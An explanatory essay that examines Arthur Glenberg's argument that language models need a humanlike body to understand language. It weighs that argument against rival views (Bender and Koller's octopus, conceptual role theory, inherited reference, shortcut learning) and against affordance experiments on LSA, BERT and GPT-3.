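# Replies to Arthur Glenberg's argument that language models need a body to understand

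## Glenberg's argument that understanding needs a body

Arthur Glenberg, a psychologist and professor emeritus at Arizona State University, argues that people understand language through what their bodies can do, so a computer program without a humanlike body cannot understand it as people do. His view belongs to embodied cognition, a family of theories on which thinking and understanding depend on the body's capacities for perception, action and emotion. Dove (2021), in *Embodied Cognition*, contrasts these theories with the older view that the mind is a kind of computer, which turns sensory input into symbols and then transforms them by rules. Glenberg argued against that older view in the 1990s, then applied the same argument to a computer model of word meaning in 2000 and to ChatGPT in 2023.

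### Affordances and the statistics of words

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a creature with a given body. The psychologist J.J. Gibson introduced the term in the 1960s to describe how people look past an object's surface and infer what they can use it for, according to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). For example, a broom affords sweeping and a ladder affords climbing. The same object affords different things to creatures with different bodies. *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (Glenberg and Robertson, 2000) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. It also affords protection against a snarling dog to an adult who can lift it, but not to a small child. Experience and goals then narrow the choice of action. A museum chair would hold a visitor, but visitors have learned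 not to sit on it.

Glenberg had already based a theory of meaning on affordances. *What memory is for* (Glenberg, 1997) proposed that the meaning of an object, event or sentence to a particular person is what that person can do with it. Sunsets are a difficult case because nobody can do anything with one. Glenberg replied that a beautiful sunset is a context that suggests actions in keeping with warmth, relaxation and a good beer. This is a broad notion of action, and broadening it further would make the theory rule out less.

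The models that Glenberg criticises are distributional, which means they learn about words only from the contexts in which they occur in text. His target in 2000 was mainly Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), which Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais presented in 1997. In one version they took 30,473 encyclopedia articles, counted how often each of some 60,000 words occurred in each article, took logarithms of the counts and compressed the resulting table so that each word had a vector, a list of 300 to 400 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vector of a sentence is the average of its words' vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors is used to measure how coherent the two sentences are together.

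A large language model (LLM) is a far bigger neural network. Its developers first train it to predict text, and often train it further on images, human feedback or tasks. *How important is language for human-like intelligence* (Lupyan et al., 2026) describes the first stage, in which the network predicts what comes next, then adjusts its internal weights to reduce the error. Unlike LSA, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, an LLM computes a new representation of the word from the text around it.

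### The traveller with a dictionary

Grounding is the connection of words or symbols to something other than more symbols, such as perception or action. Glenberg and Robertson adapted a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad to show why symbols need grounding. A traveller lands in a country whose language she does not speak and sees a sign at the airport. She has only a dictionary written entirely in that language. She looks up the first word of the sign, but the definition is made of words she does not know, and so are the definitions of those words. She can keep tracing relations among the words without ever learning what any of them means. This is the symbol grounding problem. Trott points out in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that an LLM trained only on text resembles the traveller, because it in effect defines each word by the words that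 appear around it.

The natural solution is to attach the symbols to things in the world. Glenberg and Robertson doubt that this can work for arbitrary symbols, because such a symbol either applies to a thing or does not, while most things in nature blend into one another. They also borrow the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the relations among symbols cannot by themselves determine what the symbols are about, because any system of such relations fits many different collections of things equally well, much as one set of equations can describe many physical systems.

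### The Indexical Hypothesis

Glenberg and Robertson propose an alternative account of understanding, the Indexical Hypothesis, that does not use arbitrary symbols. They illustrate it with the sentence "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb."

A reader first links, or "indexes", the phrases to objects. "The chair" may pick out a real chair in the room or a perceptual symbol, which is a mental stand-in that keeps some of the chair's look. The reader then derives affordances from that object or symbol, not from the word. A chair, for example, would bear a man's weight and raise him towards the ceiling. Finally, the reader combines, or "meshes", the affordances of the chair and of Jareb into one doable action, guided by syntax, which puts Jareb on the chair and not under it. If Jareb is a goldfish or a baby, the combination fails and the sentence makes no sense. The limits on combining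 come from biology and physics, not logic, which is why a person can eat while sitting but cannot jump while sitting.

A second pair of sentences makes the point better. After wading barefoot in a lake, Erik dries his feet with his shirt in one sentence and with his glasses in the other. Both sentences are grammatical, and "glasses" is about as weakly associated with "dry" as "shirt" is, but only the shirt makes sense. If the reader learns that Erik was clowning around in a huge pair of glasses carved out of sponge, the odd sentence makes sense too, because the same word now refers to a different object.

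Glenberg presented his work on language models at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in April 2022, together with Cameron Jones, then a doctoral student in cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) reports one objection from the discussion, that causal knowledge may be more basic than affordances, because people draw causal conclusions about things they could never interact with. They can work out, for example, that the moon would melt and then vaporise if it fell into the sun. Glenberg suggested that people reason about such cases by analogy with familiar ones, such as ice melting in a hot drink or a pot of water boiling away.

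The reply explains where the knowledge might come from, but it seems to concede part of the point. To use the hot drink as a guide to the moon, a person has to see that heat and melting carry over but drinkability does not, and seeing this already looks like causal knowledge. Texts are full of statements about causes, and a machine without hands might learn more from those than from a theory of what hands can do.

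### The argument of 2000 against arbitrary symbols

Glenberg and Robertson ran experiments in which people easily told sensible new uses of objects from senseless ones and LSA did not. These results counted against only one program, but Glenberg and Robertson wanted to show that no system of arbitrary symbols could make this distinction, even in principle.

Their test case is a man in a freezing wind who covers his face with either a newspaper or a matchbook. They call a combination new if the system stores no ready-made fact about it and has to work out the answer. Because English words help a human reader, they then replace them with symbols and put the question as the machine would receive it: can symbol 10011001 stand in relation 11110001 to symbol 10011010? They consider four procedures for answering it.

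A person can imagine the newspaper against the face and see that it fits, but a machine that puts its symbols for the two side by side only gets a longer string of digits, because the digits have nothing of the newspaper's shape. Detailed codes for shape do not help, since they are arbitrary too.

Perhaps the machine could use detailed codes to draw a picture and check the fit in the picture. Glenberg and Robertson answer that the machine would then be relying on the picture rather than the codes. They add that if a function can turn the codes into a picture, the codes were never arbitrary, because the function ties them to perception.

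Logical deduction from thousands of facts about each object involves more possible chains of inference than any computer can handle. A worse problem is that deduction leads to conclusions that readers of the sentence don't draw. For example, a matchbook is cardboard, people recycle cardboard, and recycled cardboard can become a large sheet of newsprint, so a matchbook can cover a face.

In *constraint satisfaction*, the machine weighs many linked facts at once, including statistics about which things go together, and settles on the best overall fit. It would still rate the matchbook as possible but unlikely, and Glenberg and Robertson see no way to tell from a low score that an idea is nonsense, because sensible new ideas can also break strong constraints. For example, snapping a pencil ruins it, and pushing half of it through a tennis ball ruins the ball, but together they make a usable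 spinner for a board game.

This last rejection is the weakest of the four. The pencil and ball examples show that fixed constraints mislead, because which constraints matter depends on the situation, but they don't rule out a system that learns which ones matter in each situation. An LLM at least has the right structure for learning this, since it computes each word's representation from its context.

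But the most doubtful step is extending the argument to learned vectors. Glenberg and Robertson grant that an LSA vector is in some sense grounded in the many strings of words from which it is computed. They reply that each word is still an arbitrary mark to the computer, and that accumulating relations among arbitrary marks cannot produce symbols that combine appropriately. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. The word "newspaper" is arbitrary, and so is its vector taken alone, since one could rotate the whole space of vectors without changing the relations among them. But those relations are not arbitrary. They reflect how people write about newspapers, wind and faces, which depends partly on newspapers being wide, light and easy to fold. Experiments are needed to show whether text preserves enough of this information to distinguish the newspaper from the matchbook.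 A similar point applies to the remark about images. If some function maps codes learned from text to shapes, the codes are not arbitrary, and nothing in the argument rules out such a function.

Glenberg returned to learned relations in 2008, when he and Mehta argued in *Constraint on covariation* that meaning causes words to covary, not the reverse, and hence that covariation is not meaning. That is plausible, but it helps the older argument less than it might seem, because an effect can reveal a good deal about its cause, as a footprint does about a foot.

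Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and LLMs represent about 4,442 word concepts. They found that the two differ in the features tied to the senses and to movement, as Glenberg would expect. This is the best recent support for his argument, but it is a finding about particular models. Showing that no model could learn these features from text, even in principle, would need a different kind of evidence.

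Glenberg and Robertson acknowledge that the Indexical Hypothesis needs "greater specification of virtually all of its presumed processes": how people parse a sentence, how they index a phrase to an object, how they derive affordances and how meshing works. Glenberg had earlier set aside, as "a deep problem", the question of how arbitrary words become connected with bodily representations, which is much of the traveller's difficulty too. He and Robertson argue in their defence that embodied theories may turn out wrong but "are not doomed in principle", whereas theories built on ungrounded symbols are. Their case depends almost entirely on this "in principle" argument, because their theory has few worked-out mechanisms, while the competing models can be run.

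### The 2023 essay and its three claims

Glenberg and Jones made the argument for a general audience in an April 2023 essay for The Conversation. Their main example was GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first release of ChatGPT. They wrote that it had learned which words tend to follow which, but "doesn't have the foggiest idea" what the words mean to a human being. People know the look, feel and weight of a paper sandwich wrapper, so they can see that it would scrunch into a ball for a game of hoops. Glenberg and Jones argued that a model without arms and hands cannot determine such affordances and "can only fake them if it has run across something similar" in its training text. They added that the model does not need to get anything done with its words. They concluded that an LLM will not understand language as humans do "without having a humanlike body, senses, purposes and ways of life."

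That demand goes well beyond the argument of 2000, which shows at most that symbols need some tie to perception or action. A robot with a camera and a gripper has such a tie but no way of life. The role of purposes comes from the theory of meaning, in which a person's goals help determine what an object affords. Glenberg appears to have made no public statement about LLMs since the essay, so his recorded view doesn't cover models after GPT-4.

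The essay runs together three claims that can stand or fall separately.

**Text alone cannot yield correct judgments about new uses of objects.** This claim is about a model's answers, and anyone can test it. If a text-only model judges enough new uses correctly, the claim is false, whatever goes on inside the model. The uses have to be new because, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* notes, models pick up affordances mostly from texts that mention them. Millhouse and colleagues report that a participant at the Santa Fe workshop suggested that learning from word statistics was enough to show that LLMs do not learn affordances, and that Jones answered that the case has to begin with differences in behaviour.

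**Models do not reach such judgments the way people do.** Glenberg's hypothesis is that people simulate the situation with the brain systems they use to perceive and act. A model could give perfect answers by some other method, so a high score does not refute this claim. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that the debate should focus on the representations and algorithms behind a model's behaviour, and that it is too early to dismiss LLMs as models of human understanding because they lack grounding. Whether people understand language through simulation is also unsettled. One well-known piece of evidence for it was the action-sentence compatibility effect, in which people respond faster when the movement they have to make matches the direction of the action in a sentence. Glenberg co-authored a preregistered study across several laboratories that failed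 to replicate the effect, according to his publication list at Arizona State University.

**Without a body there is no humanlike understanding.** The strength of this claim depends partly on how humanlike the understanding has to be. Glenberg accepted that people with different bodies understand the world somewhat differently, so that an object can be a chair for a child but not for an ageing grandfather. He relied on the broad similarity of human bodies to give people a common core of understanding. The claim also depends on whether a working body is needed now or only in the past. At the Santa Fe workshop, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa observed that patients paralysed by neuromuscular blocking drugs remain conscious and go on thinking, and a participant added that people with locked-in syndrome have written whole books by blinking. These cases count against any need for present movement.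 But those patients had years of bodily experience to draw on, so their cases leave open whether a mind could understand without such experience, which an LLM also lacks.

Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem, holds this last claim, or one close to it, and is still impressed by what text can do. In *Language Writ Large* (2025), he answers the question of whether LLMs understand with "no, but". The "but" refers to their performance, and he suggests that some of its apparent coherence and depth may come from constraints inherent in human language at very large scale.

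## Rival arguments about meaning: the octopus, conceptual role and the 2023 survey

Most researchers who argue about whether language models understand start by asking what has to connect a word to anything besides other words, a more general question than Glenberg's about affordances. Depending on the answer, Glenberg may be asking for too much, for the wrong thing, or for something that text already contains.

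### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use expression e to evoke intent i, and to understand e is to recover i.

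Listeners infer a speaker's intent by combining an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context, with what they know about the situation. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means tucking a hand inside a coat. The intent can also concern something non-physical, such as a bank account, a file system or an imaginary world.

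In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will answer A. Then he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mainly social. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but he remembers how B used to answer similar messages, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!" That may satisfy A, but only because she reads sense into it. Finally, a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the couple of sticks she has, but the octopus has no idea what she means.

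The bear scene is an affordance problem much like those Glenberg and Robertson gave their readers, with ordinary objects, a person with hands, an urgent goal and a use that nobody has described before. Bender and Koller put a version of A's question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Bender and Koller therefore support Glenberg's claim that text alone cannot yield correct judgments about new uses of objects, and good advice about the sticks from a text-only model would count against them as much as against him. They also say that the task takes reasoning and creative thinking, so a weak model could fail it for reasons unrelated to meaning.

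But they ask for much less than Glenberg does. The octopus already has a body, with senses and arms, and lacks only a connection between his own life and the messages. Bender and Koller allow that a learner might get such a connection from photographs paired with text or, for a programming language, from unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should produce. A camera on the beach might therefore satisfy them, at least in part. It would not satisfy Glenberg, because an octopus and a person can do different things with a stick. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment (2026)* takes this middle position in its title.

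Their evidence from child development supports the same conclusion. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who played with them, but not from television. Glenberg and Robertson also appealed to children's failure to learn language from television. But in Bender and Koller's account, television lacks a partner who attends to the same thing as the child. A machine might share attention with someone without having hands or getting hungry.

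Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text could make up for the missing connection, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This argument holds only if the octopus learns by memorising. Someone who has learned to add does not remember every sum, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that language models learned to add integers although Bender and Koller had predicted that they could not. He compares the octopus to astronomers, who predicted the motions of the planets long before they could explain them. If the octopus prefers simple theories, he might arrive at a roughly correct account of life on the islands, with help from the tides and the daylight that he shares with A and B.

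The comparison makes it plausible that a learner can infer hidden structure from messages, but it is less convincing about what that structure describes. The astronomers could see the planets, whereas the octopus faces Putnam's problem again, because many different worlds might fit its theory.

A few fixed points might solve that problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid world written out as text. The model could then use direction words that the examples had not covered. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed the examples only to match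 those relations to the grid.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* similarly reports that a linear transformation can map word vectors from a language model onto vectors from a separately trained vision model closely enough to retrieve the right visual concepts. A linear transformation can rotate, stretch or flatten a space, but it cannot add missing relations, so the text must already have contained much of the arrangement. Bender and Koller would insist that something outside the text still has to determine the transformation, but that is a small requirement and falls far short of a humanlike body.

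Bender and Koller's position is hard to test because they can deny that a task requires understanding once a model does it well. They discuss translation programs that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If these became as accurate as programs trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their thesis. They reply that accurate translation may not require understanding. They also say that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. But if they give the same reply about every test a model passes, no result can contradict their thesis, and it no longer predicts anything.

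### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus argument assumes that reference determines meaning, which is what it needs to prove. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out in the world. People easily think about justice, aphid-sized accordions and perpetual motion machines, although nobody can point to any of these.

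Even for words for ordinary objects, meaning seems not to depend mainly on reference. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, issue stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, or issue stamps that exist only as records online. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Anyone who knows the word can accept these cases without having thought of them before, so the concept cannot consist of a stock of known stamps. In each case, roughly, one pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

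According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning is the part it plays among other concepts. For a stamp, these include payment, letter and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill also use the equation f = ma, which states how force, mass and acceleration are related without exactly defining any of them. Most people who use the equation meaningfully could say little about what force or mass ultimately is. On this view, reference is an optional part of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts but not others.

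This answers the claim that models lack reference better than it answers Bender and Koller's full definition of meaning, which concerns what speakers intend. Piantadosi and Hill treat intention separately, arguing that a model turns internal states into words, so its words express whatever conceptual roles those states have. They also think large models probably do some implicit planning.

They argue that text contains conceptual roles because human conceptual roles produced it. A learner may therefore be able to work backwards from the text to those roles, as one can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. They describe text as a low-dimensional projection of the way people use concepts in thought. They point out that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a dynamical system with many variables by measuring a single variable over time.

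The method can recover a hidden variable only if that variable affects the measured one. The stiffness of newspaper, for example, must affect what people write for a learner to recover it from text, and people rarely write down what every reader knows from handling newspapers.

These arguments affect Glenberg's position less than one might expect, because he also denies that reference determines meaning. Glenberg and Robertson rejected the mapping of symbols to referents before they proposed affordances, and they denied that a word such as "chair" has a fixed meaning. They could even adopt the postage stamp example, because paying, sticking and sending are actions. The stranger stamps are harder for them to explain. Licking a gummed stamp and paying for one online have almost nothing in common as bodily movements, and are united by the postal system. To cover both, Glenberg would need a notion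 of action about as broad as the one he used for sunsets.

Glenberg and Robertson disagree with Piantadosi and Hill about whether relations among internal states are enough for meaning. Glenberg and Robertson think that adding more relations does not help the traveller with the dictionary, while Piantadosi and Hill think that relations are most of what there is to learn. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a text-only model could in principle judge new uses of objects correctly. They give a reason to expect this but do not demonstrate it with newspapers and matchbooks.

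They also dispute Glenberg's claim that models work differently from people. They think models approximate the way human concepts work, and cite studies in which the relations among a model's representations resemble those in human judgments and brain recordings. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because two systems could organise concepts alike and still use different methods to decide whether a newspaper will keep out the wind.

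They come close to agreeing with Glenberg about humanlike understanding. They write that experience of agency and of "a perceptual environment similar to our own" may lead to the richest, most humanlike understanding in machines. But they think this experience would add to an understanding that models already have, just as the discovery that water is H₂O added to a concept that was already meaningful to people. Glenberg thinks that models do not yet understand what words mean to people.

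Several recent replies discuss this view. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models (2025)* objects that human conceptual roles are themselves grounded in sensorimotor experience and social practice, and that models therefore learn only "shadows of meaningful human language use". The premise is plausible and close to Glenberg's own view, but it concerns where the roles came from. The objection still needs an argument that a role loses its meaning when a system with a different history acquires it.

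*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* raises a different doubt, that the inferential patterns in language models may not resemble the processing that conceptual role theory describes. If they do not, Glenberg would be right that models do not reach their judgments as people do, but the reasons need not involve the body.

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models (2025)* suggests that the two sides mean different things by "meaning". The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference from its sense, which is roughly how it presents what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If meaning includes sense, one can argue that a model's representations carry some meaning. This answers part of Bender and Koller's argument but very little of Glenberg's, because an affordance is neither a sense nor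 a referent.

### What text inherits from people

A model's words might also refer to things because of the people who wrote its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student named Luke who has read about the mathematician Peano only in one short article, which wrongly says that Peano, rather than Gödel, proved that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

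People can refer to elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart, partly because they defer to experts. The words in a model's training text have the same history of use, so the model's words may refer too, provided the model counts as part of the community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen see some reason to think it does, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words stand in that relation, which they might do even if the model has no access to it. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the history of words can determine what they are about, which Putnam showed that relations among symbols cannot do. Glenberg can accept all of this, because a speaker can easily inherit a word's reference without knowing much about the thing it refers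 to. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms, but may have no idea which wood would make a better axe handle.

*Building semantic memory from embodied and distributional language experience* (Davis and Yee, 2021) is more of a challenge to Glenberg because it argues that text itself records bodily experience. People process the word "attic" faster at the top of a screen and "basement" faster at the bottom, and psychologists took this as evidence that readers simulate the places. But when a written English sentence contains both words, "attic" usually comes first, and this order explained the effect better than a measure of the words' typical locations did. Readers may have been relying on word order, which reflects the layout of a house.

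That weakens Glenberg's position because it gives a text-only model a possible source of knowledge about the physical world and removes some of the evidence that people understand words by simulation. Davis and Yee still give simulation a role. They describe the record of the world in language as rougher than perception but good enough for quick processing, and they say fuller simulation takes over when people process language more slowly.

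They also describe models that combine text statistics with people's descriptions of how things look, feel and taste. If such a model has sensory information about coffee but not tea, it can still infer some of tea's properties, because the two words occur in similar contexts. A text-only model has no separate sensory information to start from. It has only the written record, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that models recover the sensory and motor parts of that record poorly.

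### Shortcuts and a divided field

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), a survey published in PNAS in 2023, sets out the case for each side. It does not name Glenberg, but it mentions theories in which concepts depend on embodied metaphors or simulations. Its closest example to his argument is the word "tickle". People know what a tickle is because they have bodies, while a model can use the word but has never had the sensation. The example is persuasive because a tickle is mostly a sensation. It applies less to newspapers and wind, where the question is what will work. A model could conceivably answer that correctly without feeling anything.

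To show how divided researchers were, Mitchell and Krakauer cite a poll that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). The poll asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% of 480 respondents agreed and 49% disagreed. Although 480 people completed the poll, the published results cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues. Those 327 were about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and Americans were heavily overrepresented.

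Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from sources such as images, sensors or actuators, so some researchers thought a connection to the world made the difference. Only 36% thought text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle. None of these answers directly addresses Glenberg's strongest claim, because a "non-trivial" understanding need not be humanlike.

Mitchell and Krakauer's discussion of *shortcut learning* is more useful for judging his argument. A system learns a shortcut when it does well on a test by using accidental patterns in the data. In one reasoning test, each item gave an argument and two statements, and the task was to choose the statement consistent with the argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The statements were that grand theft auto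 is a felony and that it is not. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored almost as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the items so these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than chance.

Accidental patterns could spoil a test of affordances in the same way. A model might choose paper for fanning because "paper" and "fan" often occur together, with no information about what paper does to air. Changing the items can remedy this, as the researchers did with BERT. Mitchell and Krakauer worry that at the scale of newer models any test may contain correlations too complex for people to notice. That is possible, but as a general objection it would discount every success in advance, so looking for particular failures is more informative.

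van Duijn and colleagues report one such failure. GPT-4, from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the solution was a likely sentence, but in only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Later models trained to reason did much better, although their accuracy still depended on how probable the solution was. This supports Glenberg's claim that models reach answers by a different route, since people show such effects much more weakly. It does not show that the route fails.

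Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the debate to three questions. Is it a category mistake to say that language models understand? Do the models, without physical experience, form something like the mental models that people use? If they don't, could their enormous stores of correlations produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, or a kind of understanding that people lack? Glenberg would answer no to the second question, at least for humanlike mental models. In his argument against new uses, he also answers no to part of the third, the part that experiments can test most directly.

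They themselves suggest that there are several modes of understanding. Human understanding needs little data and relies on compact causal models, such as Newton's account of planetary motion. Systems like language models exploit correlations on a vast scale, and may suit problems that require a great deal of recorded knowledge. On this view, Glenberg could be right that a disembodied model has no humanlike understanding, but the model might still understand in some other way. He said little about that possibility in his 2023 essay.

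### A paper map over the coals

Glenberg and Jones asked GPT-3 whether a paper map or a stone would be better for fanning barbecue coals, and it chose the stone. Their essay, *It takes a body to understand the world*, reports that GPT-4, which was also trained on images, chose the map. Suppose a model trained only on text also chooses the map.

Bender and Koller could say that one right answer proves little, because the octopus can also respond acceptably to messages that resemble earlier ones. If the model kept choosing correctly in cases unlike anything in its training text, they would have to give up their prediction or decide, as they did with translation, that the task never required understanding. Piantadosi and Hill would count the choice as evidence that the model has part of the conceptual role of "map", which includes the facts that maps are made of paper and that paper is light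 and flat. Davis and Yee would not be surprised, since people who have handled paper and fires also write about them.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument applies to either choice. If a model's words refer at all, GPT-3's "stone" referred to stones, and its mistake was to say something false about them. Mitchell and Krakauer would want to vary the question, perhaps by soaking the map in water or replacing the stone with a dinner plate, to see whether the answers change as they should. If the answers did, a simple shortcut would be a less likely explanation, but we still wouldn't know whether the model had reached them as a person would.

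Glenberg and Jones suggested that GPT-4 might have succeeded because it had learned from earlier inputs, was larger or had seen images. They then looked for a harder case and found that, for holding water, GPT-4 preferred a cup with its bottom cut off to a lightbulb with its bottom cut off. Such cases are a reasonable test of whether a model can judge new uses of objects, but they cannot test the further claim that humanlike understanding requires a humanlike body. On that view, a model without such a body would lack humanlike understanding even if it answered every question correctly.

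## Tests of whether models know what objects can be used for

The story of Erik, who dries his wet feet with either his shirt or his glasses, has a third version in which he uses his towel. The shirt and the towel would both work, but people associate only the towel with drying. A program that tracks only which words occur together should therefore favour the towel and barely distinguish between the shirt and the glasses.

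Glenberg and Robertson called the shirt version "afforded", the glasses version "nonafforded" and the towel version "related". Comparing the shirt and glasses versions tests for knowledge of affordances, and comparing the towel and shirt versions tests for mere association.

### The experiments of 2000

For their first experiment, Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 scenarios and used LSA to match the afforded and nonafforded versions. For each sentence they computed two cosines, one between the sentence and the lines that set the scene, and one between the object and a key word, such as "newspaper" and "face" in the story of the man in the freezing wind. The afforded and nonafforded versions scored almost the same, with 0.42 and 0.43 on the first measure and 0.06 each on the second. The related versions scored 0.43 on the first measure and 0.25 on the second.

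Then 24 students rated every version from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Those who rated sensibility first gave the afforded versions an average of 4.32, the nonafforded versions 1.31 and the related versions 6.10.

Glenberg and Robertson had matched the sentences on purpose, so LSA could not tell them apart. The result shows that people use information that LSA cosines leave out. It doesn't show how often LSA would make mistakes on ordinary text, but another of their examples suggests that such mistakes would not be rare. After a sentence introducing classical conditioning, LSA gave a cosine of 0.36 to "The procedure is based on pairing two types of stimuli" and 0.38 to the same sentence ending in "two types of Pavlov".

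The students also rated how easily they could imagine each scene, and within each type of sentence these ratings correlated at 0.90 or above with their ratings of how sensible the sentences were. Glenberg and Robertson took this as support for their view that people judge a sentence by trying to combine the affordances in it. But the same students gave both ratings, and someone who had worked out in some other way that a matchbook cannot cover a face would presumably also say that the scene was hard to imagine.

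A second experiment, with 40 students, addressed the concern that objects such as matchbooks are just odd things to mention. Each object now appeared in both an afforded sentence, where it suited the action, and a nonafforded one, where it didn't. In one example, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. If she gets down on her hands and knees to scrape off beer stains, it makes sense for them to be on the floor tile but not the ceiling tile. If she sticks a broom up to dislodge some gum, the ceiling tile makes sense and the floor tile doesn't. Students who rated sensibility first gave the afforded sentences an average of 5.34 and the nonafforded ones 2.25, while the average LSA cosines were 0.31 and 0.30.

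In the third experiment, 42 students read nouns turned into verbs. In one story, Lori's new table has one short leg, and she spots a pile of hardcover books. The story then says, "She booked the leg." In another version, Lori bangs her leg while hunting for a textbook. Students paraphrased such sentences as intended 96% of the time in stories like the first, but 13% of the time in stories like the second. Among the sentences that made sense, those with higher LSA cosines tended to get lower ratings.

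Curt Burgess, who had helped develop another of the criticized distributional models, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (Burgess, 2000). He objected that Glenberg and Robertson had not given the models suitable experience before testing them, though they had done so for people. He also objected that they had tested a model of how the mind represents words as if it were a model of how people process sentences.

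Glenberg and Robertson answered the first objection by pointing out that their students had no experience of sweaters stuffed with leaves either. The students had handled sweaters and leaves, but that supports Glenberg's position as much as Burgess's. The second objection is stronger. LSA's averaging ignores word order, so "Erik dried his feet with his shirt" and "Erik dried his shirt with his feet" get the same vector. The failure might therefore come from the averaging and not from the word vectors. Still, Landauer had claimed that LSA could model how word meanings combine, so it was fair to test that claim.

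In *Perceptual Inference Through Global Lexical Similarity* (2012), Brendan Johns and Michael Jones changed the word vectors themselves by combining text statistics with perceptual information that people had supplied about words. When they applied the method to the scenarios from 2000, the verb and object vectors were most similar in the related versions, less similar in the afforded ones and least similar in the nonafforded ones, the same order as the human ratings. So perceptual information may well have been what LSA lacked, as Glenberg would expect. But the model had no body and got this information from people's reports.

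### GPT-3 and the same 18 scenarios

In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) gave the 18 scenarios to three neural language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. Cameron Jones, the first author, also wrote the 2023 essay with Glenberg, who supplied the original sentences. BERT and RoBERTa have about 340 million adjustable weights each, while GPT-3 has 175 billion and was trained on much more text.

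The main measure was surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a word. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. If a model has learned what shirts and glasses can be used for, its surprisal should be higher for "glasses" than for "shirt".

Only GPT-3 showed a significant difference between the afforded and nonafforded versions (shirt and glasses, p = 0.003). It showed no significant difference between the related and afforded versions (towel and shirt). RoBERTa's surprisal separated the related versions from the afforded ones but not the afforded from the nonafforded, as one would expect from association alone.

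The researchers then collected new ratings from 123 students. Each student saw only one version of each scenario, so they could not compare the shirt with the glasses. The students again found the afforded versions much more sensible than the nonafforded ones. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variance in these ratings. The label "afforded" or "nonafforded" explained 34%, and adding it to surprisal improved the predictions (p < 0.001).

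GPT-3, which learned only from text, had higher surprisal for the nonafforded uses, even though the items were designed so that simple association would not help. This weakens the claim that text alone cannot yield correct judgments about new uses, because one text-only model that succeeds to any real degree is enough to show that text carries some of the information. It does not weaken the claim that models reach such judgments differently from people. Surprisal accounted for much less than the whole effect of the label. If it had accounted for all of it, one could have argued that people also rely on word statistics.

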